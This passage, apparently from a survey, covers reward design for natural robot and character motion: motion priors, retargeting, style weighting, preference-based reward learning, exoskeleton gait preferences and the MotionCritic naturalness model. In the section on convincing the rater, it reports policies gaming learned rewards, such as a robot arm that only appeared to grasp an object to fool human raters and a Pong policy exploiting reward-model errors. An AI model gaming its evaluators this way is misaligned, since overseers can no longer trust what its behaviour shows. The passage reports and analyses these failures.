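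Escontrela and colleagues suggest that their policy moves efficiently because it imitates dogs, which evolved an efficient way of moving over millions of years. But in Wang and colleagues' work on landing impacts, the policy that imitated a dog used more energy than the one trained on hand-written terms. Whether imitation saves energy evidently depends on the hand-written reward it is compared with. The one that Escontrela and colleagues used penalised torque only lightly and had no term for power.

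The experiment showed that a few seconds of motion data can replace 13 reward terms and still produce a policy that works on a real robot. It did not establish that the gaits looked more natural, because nobody outside the team rated them.

### From discriminators to generated poses

Humanoid researchers soon looked for a more specific signal than the discriminator's single number. *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior* (2025) calls adversarial style rewards unstable and ambiguous. Its method, GMP, trains a generator on human movement, then freezes it. During the robot's training, the generator produces a natural next pose, and the policy receives reward for matching that pose's joint angles and positions.

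In *RuN*, Li and colleagues divided the work differently. They started with AMASS, a library of about 40 hours of human motion capture, fitted the movements to the Unitree G1 humanoid, and kept 400 walking and running sequences. A generator learned to predict the next pose from the current pose and a speed command. The robot's policy then adds a correction to each pose:

$$q_{\text{target}} = q_{\text{ref}} + a_{\text{res}}$$

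Here q_ref is the generator's pose, a_res is the policy's correction, and q_target is sent to the motors. The generator doesn't account for friction or pushes, so the policy has to keep the robot upright, but it doesn't have to learn to walk from scratch.

The team compared *RuN* with three other methods in simulation. They measured naturalness with the Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of the robot's movement with those of recorded human movement. A lower distance means a closer match.

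| Method | Distance from human movement | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Gym (no recordings) | 3.87 | 0.273 |
| AMP | 2.82 | 0.290 |
| GMP | 1.19 | 0.317 |
| RuN | 0.88 | 0.287 |

*RuN* moved most like the recordings and lost little accuracy. The real G1 also went smoothly from standing to running at 2.5 metres per second. However, the study measured naturalness by resemblance to recorded people, which the method is trained to achieve, and used no human raters.

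The generator alone was not enough to preserve the style. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for staying close to the generated joint positions, the distance rose to 4.06, which was worse than for the method without recordings. The corrections could evidently override the natural pose, so *RuN* still needs a tracking reward with a weight and a tolerance. When they removed the task reward instead, the robot kept its style, with a distance of 0.95, but missed the commanded speed by 1.69 metres per second.

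Companies also use recorded or reference movement. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, describes its walking controller in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The company rewards the robot for mimicking human walking trajectories so that it lands on its heels, pushes off with its toes and swings its arms in time with its legs. Other reward terms cover speed, power use and robustness. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network, but the account is the company's own and includes no measurements of naturalness.

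Recent papers still use a discriminator. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses *AMP*'s formula unchanged, and *DAMP* (2026), another humanoid controller, still adds a weighted style reward to a weighted task reward. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) also lets users steer a prior of this kind through their preferences.

### Which recordings, and on which body

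How researchers select and prepare the recordings affects which movements the robot learns as natural. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* uses 127 walking clips from AMASS, because its aim is a prior for walking rather than for movement in general. Li and colleagues added a mirror image of every sequence they selected, which evens out any bias toward one leg. Most of their sequences had speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, so they sampled the faster ones more often during training.

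Covering more gaits can make the learned movement less natural. *Hiking in the Wild* trained walking and running separately because training them together produced fast walking with long strides instead of a natural run. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a motion prior helped with walking-type gaits but made running and jumping smaller and less expressive, so it used the prior only for the walking-type gaits.

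A policy may also learn only a few of the movements in a varied collection, a failure called *mode collapse*. Peng and colleagues list it among *AMP*'s limitations, and the formula for D shows how it can persist. Suppose the recordings are half walking and half running, and the character only walks. For walking, p is 0.5 and q is 1, so D is −1/3 and the reward is about 0.56. A good run would earn close to 1, but a clumsy first attempt at running resembles nothing in the recordings and earns close to 0. The character may therefore never learn to run well.

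The designer must then map the recordings onto a different body, a step called *retargeting*. For the A1, Escontrela and colleagues calculated joint angles that put the robot's limbs in positions corresponding to the dog's. *DeepMimic* copied human joint angles directly to a simulated Atlas robot almost four times as heavy as its usual character. Atlas learned to run and do a backflip, but its gait on stairs was awkward, perhaps because the original clip showed walking on flat ground.

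Retargeting recorded movement to a new body preserves positions and timing but not forces, and some of the movements may be impossible for that body. The movements it preserves can also look unnatural on the new body. In one case, a simulated toy-sized dog used spine movements from real beagles, and viewers found these the least natural.

*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator quantities such as the movement of the centre of mass and the forces at the feet, instead of joint positions. The reference data come from an optimisation program that computes suitable movements for the robot, so no person has to demonstrate them, and the target is no longer defined by resemblance to a person. The robot balanced better than with *AMP*. It could take a 16.7% stronger push and still recover in 80% of trials, and it recovered in about half the time.

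### How much style

Adding a style reward again requires choosing how much weight to give style relative to the task. *DeepMimic* gave 70% of the weight to imitation, Escontrela and colleagues gave 65% to style, *AMP* gave 50%, and *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* gave 10%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the task rewards differ in size, but there is no commonly used value.

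Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, measured how the balance between imitation and other rewards affects a gait. They trained three policies for a simulated humanoid 1.62 metres tall and weighing 65 kilograms. The first had only an imitation reward, the second added rewards for following commands and penalties for faults, and the third had no imitation reward. Fifty-one people watched a video of each gait and rated how natural it looked from 1 to 5. The team also gave each robot 300 pushes of each of three kinds.

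| | Imitation only | Balanced | No imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (median) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Energy per kilogram and metre (J) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The imitation-only robot looked best, but it fell after most pushes and could not reach 1 metre per second. The balanced one kept most of the naturalness and used the least energy. The researchers describe it as nearly as robust as the robot trained without imitation, but their figures support this only for twisting pushes. After a straight push, it recovered half as often as the robot trained without imitation.

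They adjusted the weights until the imitation and command rewards contributed about equally in each episode. With less weight on imitation, the robot quickly collected reward for following commands and its imitation stopped improving. With more, it walked well on flat ground but could not deviate from the reference movement when uneven ground or a push required it. All of this was in simulation, and each gait came from a single set of weights, so the study shows the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size.

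*Predictive Style Matching* (Nedelchev, Chaikovskaya and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, offers a better compromise. It trains a predictor that sets targets for the arms and gait according to the legs' recent movement. After a push, the targets change with the robot's movement, whereas a recorded clip would continue unchanged. On the Unitree G1, the error in upper-body style was roughly a tenth of that under a task-only reward, and the robot was no worse at avoiding falls. A robot trained to imitate more directly had an even lower style error but failed to recover about five times as often. The trade-off between style and recovery therefore comes partly from rigid timing, which researchers can fix, and it may shrink further.

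Other methods make the weights easier to set. *T-GMP* reports that its style reward made training much less sensitive to the weights, although its total reward still has four weighted parts. In Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues' *RobotKeyframing* (2024), a user specifies poses that a robot dog must reach at certain times, and a style reward based on dog recordings shapes the movement in between. The robot gets the style reward at every step but the pose reward only at the set times, so the poses count for less when the gaps are longer. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each group of rewards and put the results on a common scale before weighting them. The same weights then worked for gaps of 25 to 50 steps and gaps of 75 to 100 steps.

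### Whether to copy living bodies

These methods reward movement for resembling the recordings, whether or not the recordings are elegant. Peng and colleagues used the same formula to train a character to move convincingly like a zombie, from a single 18-second clip of shambling. The discriminator is not trained to judge whether one recorded movement is better than another. If nine-tenths of a collection shows ordinary walking and one-tenth shows a dancer's walk, a policy that matches the collection perfectly will walk like a dancer a tenth of the time. A walk more graceful than any in the collection would count as a mismatch.

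A designer who wants elegance can keep only the dancer's clips, and that may work well. But then a person has decided which clips are elegant, and the discriminator has learned to copy them. The clips also contain a limited range of movements, so they may not show how the same dancer would recover from a push or carry a box.

A gait can also look natural without being learned from a recording. Chaikovskaya and colleagues used reference movements that an optimisation program calculated for the robot's own body, and the gait that followed them most closely got the highest ratings. They argue that a walk that is efficient for a person is not optimal for a robot, which usually has a lower centre of mass.

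Park Hae-won, who leads the Hubo Lab at KAIST in South Korea, told Popular Science that engineers should treat nature as "one reference point" and a source of ideas, without replicating it directly. He said a machine built for speed can use wheels and doesn't need to move like a cheetah. His team's wall-climbing robot grips steel with magnets in its feet, whereas a design based on geckos would probably struggle with rust and old paint. Figure, by contrast, wants its robots to move more like people over time, and argues that a humanoid's advantage is that one machine can do many human jobs.

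Park's argument is strong where the goal is efficiency or performance. Robots have motors instead of muscles, so there is little reason to expect the best movement for an animal to be the best for a robot. But his examples mostly concern how to design a machine for a job, and a shipyard robot on a steel wall does not need to look graceful. For a robot that works among people, meeting their expectations is part of the job, so human movement may be worth copying even where it wastes some energy.

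Copying recorded movement doesn't help with movements that no living body can make. Popular Science describes Boston Dynamics' Atlas bending its wrists backwards and turning its torso through 180 degrees in a demonstration at the CES trade show in 2026. A discriminator trained on human movement would give both low scores. An artist could create examples for Atlas, as artists did for the Tyrannosaurus and the dragon in *DeepMimic*, but would then have to decide what an elegant half-turn of the torso looks like.

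## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A person can judge a movement that nobody has recorded, such as a robot turning its torso through 180 degrees, by watching the robot attempt it. But a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to score every step. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of clips and trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. The reward model then supplies the reward at every step, in place of a hand-written formula.

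### From choices to numbers

A rater watches two clips of one to two seconds side by side and picks the better one. The rater can also call a tie. If the rater answers "can't tell", the system discards the pair.

The reward model r̂ takes the robot's state and action at a single step and outputs a number. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total, R. The method assumes that people are more likely to choose a clip the further its total is ahead of the other's:

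$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person will choose one clip over another based on each clip's total reward. If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability of choosing the first clip is e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5, and a first total that is higher by 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters, so totals of 103 and 102 also give 0.73.

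Raters sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. The method therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to about 0.71 (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5).

Training fits r̂ to the raters' answers by minimising the *cross-entropy*. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the rater chose the first clip and 1.23 if the rater chose the second. Lowering the sum of these penalties raises the reward for steps that tend to appear in the clips raters choose. For a tie, the penalty is the average of the penalties for the two choices, and it is smallest when the clips' total rewards are equal.

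The allowance for random answers limits the effect of rater error. Suppose one clip's predicted reward is 10 higher than the other's, and the rater picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake. The allowance reduces the penalty from about 10 to about 3.

Choices can also settle trade-offs that a designer would otherwise express as weights. Suppose a rater prefers an even gait to a limping one that is 0.1 metres per second faster, but prefers the limping gait when it is 0.3 metres per second faster. To fit both answers, the learned reward must count evenness as worth between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second of speed. But the formula infers the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. A rater who always spots and rejects a faint tremor will raise the penalty for it as if it were a serious fault, unless other comparisons set the tremor against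 something worse.

In the robot experiments, the learned reward r̂ depends on only one step at a time, so it can miss timing and phrasing just as a hand-written sum does. Christiano and colleagues mention that the reward model could instead be a network with a memory of the whole sequence.

### Practice, comparison and fitting in parallel

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy controls the robot and learns, through an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to collect reward from the current reward model.
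2. The system picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

The system trains an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and uses their average as the reward. To choose which pairs to show the rater, it draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the three predictions differ most, because answers about those pairs should improve the models most. Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

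Several of these ideas were older. Akrour and colleagues had learned from comparisons of whole trajectories. Wilson and colleagues had used short clips, but without answers from real people. A system called TAMER had learned from people's ratings.

The team first tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, hiding each task's existing reward function from the learner. After 700 human comparisons, the learned policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. These tests are good evidence that comparisons can recover a reward, but the hidden rewards were simple functions of distance, position and speed, and each result with human raters came from a single run.

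### A backflip from 900 choices

The backflip had no existing reward function to recover. One of the researchers compared about 900 pairs of clips in under an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so the pairs contained 45 minutes of footage, roughly 1% of that experience. The robot learned to flip backwards and land upright repeatedly.

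The hand-written reward, which took the team two hours to write, also produced a flip, but OpenAI described that flip as "a lot less elegant". This is plausible because someone comparing clips can reject a heavy landing or an awkward crouch even if nobody has written a reward term for either. The person was asked only which clip came closer to a backflip, not which was more elegant.

Still, this is weak evidence that comparisons produce more elegant movement in general. The team that judged the two flips had also written the losing reward and made the choices behind the winning flip, so the winner should suit their taste. Nobody outside the team rated the flips blind. The experiment also covered only one task, and a few more rounds of revision might have improved the hand-written reward. Yu and colleagues' study tested its humanoid jump better, by having outside volunteers vote on it.

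### What the designer still has to choose

The method has free parameters of its own. The table shows the published settings for simulated robots.

| Choice | Setting | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | How much of a movement a rater can judge |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | How fine a distinction the reward can make |
| Ensemble | Three models | Which pairs count as uncertain |
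| Candidate pairs | Ten for each one shown | How strongly the system favours uncertain pairs |
| Early comparisons | 25% of the total, from an untrained policy | How much the model learns from flailing |
| Rate of comparisons | Half the initial rate after 2 million steps | How many judgements are left for skilled movement |
| Random answers | 10% | How much one answer can change the reward |
| Reward scale | Standard deviation of 1 | How the reward compares with any other term |

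The request for a backflip doesn't determine these numbers. But the team used the same ones for the backflip as for the earlier tasks, so they seem to need less adjustment between movements than hand-written weights do.

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length to save the raters' time. Raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so shortening clips below a second or two saved little time. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per second of footage, and single frames would have required many more comparisons. A 1.5-second clip can contain an entire backflip but only a stride or two of a walk, which may be too little for a rater to notice an uneven rhythm or a slow drift to one side.

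The raters also couldn't see torque on video, so the team removed the original benchmark rewards' penalties for large torques. A designer who cares about effort therefore has to add a separate, weighted penalty for it. The simulator can also contain part of the specification. Episodes normally ended when the robot fell, which signalled that falling was bad, so the team switched this rule off to make the learner get its guidance from the raters.

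The instructions to the raters, who were contractors, contained much of the remaining specification. Raters were told to judge Hopper, the one-legged robot, first on moving to the right, with height only as a tie-breaker. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they were told to put standing upright first and use speed to the right as the tie-breaker. Ant did better with human comparisons than with comparisons generated from the true reward, apparently because raters were told to favor standing upright.

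One English sentence in the instructions to raters specified the shape of a reward curve, a choice that other designers make in code. The task was to hold the tip of an arm near a target, and raters had to judge being near for a while and then far as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A penalty on plain distance would score the two equally if their average distance was the same. A penalty on squared distance would score the steady distance higher, as the instruction required.

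Instructions for judging a natural walk would have the same problem. If raters are told to "choose the more natural clip," each must decide what "natural" means. Asking them to "prefer even steps, then quiet feet, then a relaxed arm swing" gives more consistent answers, but this is again a list of reward terms, with their order replacing numerical weights.

### Convincing the rater

A policy trained on comparisons learns to produce whatever looks right on the screen. The robot that only appeared to grasp an object fooled the raters because they saw a flat image from one camera. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to show depth, but it could do so only because someone had noticed the problem. Comfort, safety and effort are more vulnerable to this kind of error than elegance is, because raters may have no way to see them.

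Policies can also exploit errors in the reward model without fooling the raters. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a policy for the video game Pong that kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely instead of trying to win points, after human feedback had stopped early. The reward model had to estimate rewards for situations that no rater had judged, and some of its estimates were too high. A policy trained to maximise reward will tend to find those situations. Christiano and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy learns.

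For example, early clips of the backflip task show a robot flopping about, and the clip with more backward rotation is nearly always better. A reward model trained only on these clips might reward rotation without limit, and the policy might learn to spin until it crashed. Once the robot can flip, raters can compare a clean landing with an over-rotated one, which earlier clips never showed. Raters can therefore judge the finer qualities of a movement only late in training, when the schedule in the table has already slowed the rate of comparisons.

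Collecting comparisons takes human time. For one video game in 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that about five hours of comparisons cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. *PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed in two ways. The robot first explores without any feedback, so the earliest clips show more varied behaviour than random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, the system also recalculates the rewards for all the robot's past experience, so the policy can learn from it again.

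According to *MAPL* (2026), preference-based learning for legged robots remains relatively unexplored because walking has to satisfy several objectives at once.

### Style for game characters

Learned style suits computer games, where a character that moves wrongly can spoil the player's immersion. In *Acting with Style*, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) point out that the designers who decide how a character should move are often not the engineers who program it. Choosing between clips lets these designers express their preferences without having to edit a reward function.

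In 2021, Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* described a prototype that adds style to a character that can already do its task. In a simple two-dimensional test, a character had to reach a goal behind two walls. It had learned to get there quickly, so it scraped along the walls. The researchers acted as a designer who wanted it to take a more central path, as a human player might. They compared clips, trained a reward network on their choices, and continued the character's training on a weighted sum of the style and task rewards.

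The character reached the desired behaviour after 50 comparisons. The researchers had said they wanted something more nuanced than staying away from walls, but they measured style by the average distance from the nearest wall. The experiment therefore shows that 50 comparisons can teach something close to wall distance, but not whether they can teach the nuance.

The style reward also had to be balanced against the original task. At first it had too much weight, and the character failed at that task. In one example, the character went to the point furthest from the walls and ignored the goal. The researchers then tried *potential-based reward shaping*, which subtracts the previous step's style score from the current one, so the character gets no style reward for standing still in a stylish spot. If the scores over four steps are 1, 4, 5 and 2, the character receives 3, then 1, then −3, which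 add up to 1, the last score minus the first.

Shaping of this kind guarantees that the best policy for the original task remains the best, which makes it poorly suited to changing the movement. A central path and a wall-hugging path with the same start and end receive the same total for style, so a perfect learner should go back to the faster one. Aytemiz and colleagues acknowledge that shaping doesn't change the resulting behaviour and only makes it easier to reach. Microsoft Research nevertheless reports that the character kept a good task score and showed the style, perhaps because training stopped before it reached the theoretical optimum.

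The team's other tool adjusts the weight on style automatically. The designer sets the lowest acceptable task score, and the weight falls linearly from its maximum to zero as the score drops from its starting value to that limit. With a starting score of 150 and a limit of 110, a score of 130 gives style half its maximum weight. When the limit was 150, the character barely moved away from the walls because its score had no room to fall. Lower limits let it move further out.

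If the character loses one point per second, a limit of −15 means it must arrive within 15 seconds, which a designer can picture much more easily than a ratio of four to one. Like Kim and colleagues' constraints for robots, this replaces an arbitrary weight with a limit in familiar units. The designer still has to decide how much time a better style is worth. At publication, the team had not yet tested the system with designers.

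### Gaits that feel right

A person walking in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the body, can feel jolts and awkward balance that a viewer might miss. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used wearers' preferences to choose gaits for comfort. Its exoskeleton, Atalante, has 12 motorised joints and moves the wearer's legs, so the wearer's energy use did not indicate which gait they liked.

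The method searches a library of gaits that an optimisation program has already computed, rather than training a walking policy. A statistical model estimates how much the wearer would like each gait, on the assumption that similar gaits feel similar. At each trial, the system draws one plausible set of ratings from the model and picks the gait with the highest rating in that set. It therefore tries highly rated gaits more often but still tests uncertain ones. The wearer then says whether the gait was better or worse than the previous one and can suggest a longer or shorter step. The system treats a suggestion as a comparison in which the wearer preferred the suggested gait.

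Three people without walking impairments each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each then walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, lowest and in between, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits as the model had predicted.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to six features: step length, duration, width and height, and two angles of the pelvis. Ten values for each would give a million combinations, so at each trial the new method searches only the gaits along one random line through the current favourite, together with gaits that the wearer has already tried or suggested.

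Six new volunteers each did 30 trials, which took about an hour. Each then compared their predicted favourite gait with four random ones, without being told that the test had begun. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one only once. In total, the predicted gait was preferred in 20 of 24 comparisons, against 12 expected by chance. The method evidently learned something about most wearers' preferences from very few answers, but it seems to have found the wrong gait for one of them.

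Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that would explain the choices. They tested two opposed measures of balance, one favouring cautious walking with the body's weight kept over the foot and the other favouring a more dynamic step. The cautious measure predicted all of one person's choices, while the dynamic one predicted only an eighth of them. For another person, the dynamic measure predicted every choice and the cautious one predicted half. They concluded that probably no single measure accounts for what every wearer likes. Using either measure as the reward would therefore have produced a walk that some wearers found uncomfortable.

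The wearers could choose only among gaits in the engineers' library. All of these were flat-footed, so nobody could ask for a step that rolls from heel to toe. This restriction is also why so few answers were enough, since only six numbers describe each gait. A neural network policy can move in far more ways.

*Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (2020) used a related method on a two-legged robot, with people judging the walking by eye. It reports stable, efficient and natural-looking gaits within 50 trials on the real robot, though "natural" is the researchers' own description. Work on exoskeletons continues in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026).

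### Scores for peeling

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Scores can still work if raters have a clear scale. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used scores to teach a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables, a task in which quality is a matter of degree and partly subjective.

The arm first learned to peel by imitating strokes a person made by remote control. A single expert then gave each recorded stroke an overall score from 0 to 9 for how the peel looked, and gave each short segment of the stroke one of six labels for thickness. Lin and colleagues converted both into rewards between 0 and 1 using tables they set by hand. A thick peel of medium length scores 6, which becomes a reward of 0.6. A long, thick peel scores 7 (0.8), a thin one of medium length scores 8 (0.9), and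 a long, thin one scores 9 (1).

The reward at each step combines the two:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{thickness}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{overall}}$$

The weight α on the thickness reward is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If the thickness reward is below 0.1, the overall score doesn't count. Suppose a segment is slightly too thick and the whole peel gets an overall score of 8, which converts to 0.9. On an apple, the thickness reward is 0.8 and the total reward is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9, or about 0.82. On a potato, the same thickness label gives a reward of 0.5, and the total is 0.60.

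A reward model learned to predict these numbers from the robot's camera images, force readings and actions. On strokes it had not trained on, it put more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels. The researchers then kept the original policy fixed and trained a second network to correct it, giving more weight to recorded actions with higher rewards. The table shows the results of five trials per condition, scored on the same 0 to 9 scale, where any score above 3 counts as a success.

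| Training | Apple: success | Apple: score | Potato: success | Potato: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| With thickness reward | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| With overall reward | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| With both rewards | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

Neither reward alone improved on imitation, but the two together gave clearly better peels. The success rates are very uncertain because there were only five trials. For the apples, the 95% interval is 57% to 100% with both rewards and 23% to 88% with imitation only. The reward was based on the same scale used in the evaluation, so the results show that the robot learned to score well on that scale, but not that other people would prefer its peels.

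The detail in the reward, which came from human labels and hand-set numbers, also seems to have mattered. With a single reward for each whole stroke, the arm succeeded on 40% of the apples and none of the potatoes. When the reward at each step was only good or bad, it failed on every apple and potato.

Lin and colleagues argue that their tables follow the physical order of better and worse peels and so aren't free parameters in the usual sense. But that order doesn't determine how large each step should be. In the overall table, going from a medium to a long peel adds 0.2 if the peel is thick and 0.1 if it is thin. A cook who cared more about unbroken peels could reasonably reverse those values. The researchers do list the tables and weights among the method's manual parts, and they leave open how to adapt the reward to other produce, other users or experts who disagree.

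## Measuring perceived motion quality and training on it

Lin and colleagues judged their peeling robot on the same scale they had used to train it. An independent test needs a different measure of naturalness. Asking viewers every time is slow, so researchers usually compute a score instead.

Much of the work on such numbers concerns *text-to-motion generators*, AI models that turn a description such as "throw" into the movement of an animated human figure. Most are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a movement. They usually work without a physics simulator, so the figure can float, slide its feet or push a hand through its own leg.

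### What the usual numbers leave out

The simplest measure is the average distance between the figure's joints and the joints in a recording of the same action. But a recording shows only one good way to perform the action, so this error is large when a natural left-handed throw is compared with a right-handed one. When a policy tracks a recording in a simulator, the error also depends on how hard the movement is to learn. *Distinguishing Imitation Error from Intrinsic Motion Learning Difficulty* proposes scoring this difficulty separately, so that a high error on an easy movement points to a poor policy.

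The Fréchet distance, which Li and colleagues used for *RuN*, compares whole collections of movement. For a single feature with average μ and standard deviation σ, it comes down to

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

Suppose recorded steps average 70 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. A generator that produces only 60-centimetre and 80-centimetre steps, in equal numbers, has the same average and standard deviation, so its distance on this feature is zero. The measure also can't identify a single bad clip, because it scores only collections of clips.

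Other measures check for specific faults. Foot measures detect feet that slide or sink into the floor, but not a twisted arm. Smoothness measures have the same weakness as smoothness terms in a reward, because they give better scores to a figure that hardly moves.

### Choosing among four clips

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared these measures with people's choices, collected in a dataset called MotionPercept. Ten adults answered 18,260 questions, each showing four 2.5-second clips side by side. A generator made the four clips from the same prompt but different random noise, so they showed roughly the same action. Without seeing the prompt, the annotators picked the most natural clip or, for a second generator with less varied output, the worst one. They could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so only 2.3% of the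 time.

In a separate test, all ten people answered the same 312 questions. They were unanimous on 82% of them, and any two people agreed about 90% of the time. The two BIRD raters agreed much less closely on naturalness.

MotionPercept's instructions probably explain much of the agreement among its annotators. Annotators had to reject clips with distorted poses, stuttering, colliding limbs, lost balance or drifting feet. An expert also checked 10% of each batch, and annotators redid the batch if more than 10% of the checked answers were wrong. People who agree that a floating figure looks wrong may still disagree about which of two walks without such faults is more elegant, and MotionPercept contains little evidence about that.

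### MotionCritic

MotionCritic is a neural network trained to predict these choices. It receives the rotations of 24 joints and the body's position in every frame, and it outputs one score, C, for the whole clip, so it can account for timing that a step-by-step reward misses. Each question supplies three training pairs, each matching the chosen clip with one of the other three. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with C in place of a clip's summed reward. The researchers trained it on 46,740 pairs and kept 5,823 for testing.

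The table shows how often each measure picked the same clip as the annotators. Guessing would score 50%. The last column uses clips from a generator that MotionCritic had not trained on, judged by a new annotator.

| Measure | What it measures | Familiar generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint error | Distance from a recording | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Acceleration | Sudden changes of speed | 64.3% | 66.7% |
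| Jerk | Sudden changes of acceleration | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Foot-floor penetration | Feet below the floor | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| Physical foot contact | Body acceleration without firm footing | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Person-ground contact | Contact between body and ground | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| MoBERT | Quality learned from ratings of 1,400 movements | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| MotionCritic | Quality learned from choices | 85.1% | 81.4% |

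MotionCritic was most accurate on walking (94%) and least accurate on eating (78%), and its mistakes were mostly on pairs with similar scores. When Wang and colleagues retrained it and tested it only on annotators whose choices were not in the training data, its accuracy fell to 80%. Adding the smoothness and foot measures to its score made almost no difference, so it had apparently learned most of what they detect.

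Recordings may also be a poor standard for motion quality. In the same study, viewers compared 120 pairs, each with one movement recorded for the HumanAct12 dataset and one generated movement. They preferred the generated movement in 62.5% of pairs and the recorded one in 15.8%, and saw little difference in the rest. A generator that copied those recordings perfectly would have a Fréchet distance of zero, but many of its movements would look worse than the generated ones in the study.

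MotionCritic also scores some real recordings too low. In AMASS, the larger motion-capture library, it gave its lowest scores mostly to recordings of people interacting with objects that the data omit. Someone leaning on a missing table, for example, would seem to defy gravity.

### Stiffness, strength and variability

MotionCritic's scores and its annotators' judgments are both based on visible movement, but a simulated body can also be unnatural in ways that are hard to see. *Too Stiff, Too Strong, Too Smart* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposed three measures for characters controlled by trained policies.

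*Stiffness* is how strongly a body resists a disturbance. Suppose two simulated elbows follow the same path and look identical until a sudden twist of 10 newton-metres moves one by 0.1 radians and the other by 0.02. Their stiffnesses are 100 and 500 newton-metres per radian.

*Strength* compares the torques at the character's joints with what people can produce. *Variability* compares repeated attempts at the same movement. People never repeat a movement exactly, but a policy may repeat it with unnatural precision, which a single clip can't reveal.

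Xie and colleagues compared leading systems on these measures and suggested simple changes to make them more realistic. *Replication of impedance identification experiments* (2024) offers separate evidence of excess stiffness. When the researchers disturbed the elbow of a simulated arm controlled by a trained policy, it resisted more than a human elbow does. They think this is probably because the policy reacts faster and has better sensory information than a person.

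A designer could add a reward term for stiffness or strength, given human measurements to compare with. Variability is harder to reward because the training objective J is an average over trajectories. If one trajectory has a higher reward than any other, repeating it exactly gives the highest average. Natural variation would require either a reward that depends on several attempts together or noise in the body itself.

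### Training a generator on MotionCritic

Once a network can score naturalness, researchers can train on the score. Two methods from 2024 tried to match human preferences in other ways. HuTuMotion used a small amount of human feedback on representative prompts, and MotionRL applied reinforcement learning with several rewards at once.

Wang and colleagues used calculus instead of trial and error. A computer can differentiate MotionCritic's score to find how a small change in each joint angle would raise it, then adjust the generator accordingly. They started with MDM, a diffusion model that had already trained for 350,000 steps, and trained it for 800 more on

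$$L = L_{\text{MDM}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{critic}} + L_{\text{KL}}$$

L_MDM is the generator's usual loss for errors in reproducing recordings, L_critic is based on MotionCritic's score, and L_KL penalises large differences between the generator's outputs at successive steps.

Five students who had not worked on MotionPercept then compared movements from different stages of training. The table also shows an automatic measure of how often the movement matched the requested action.

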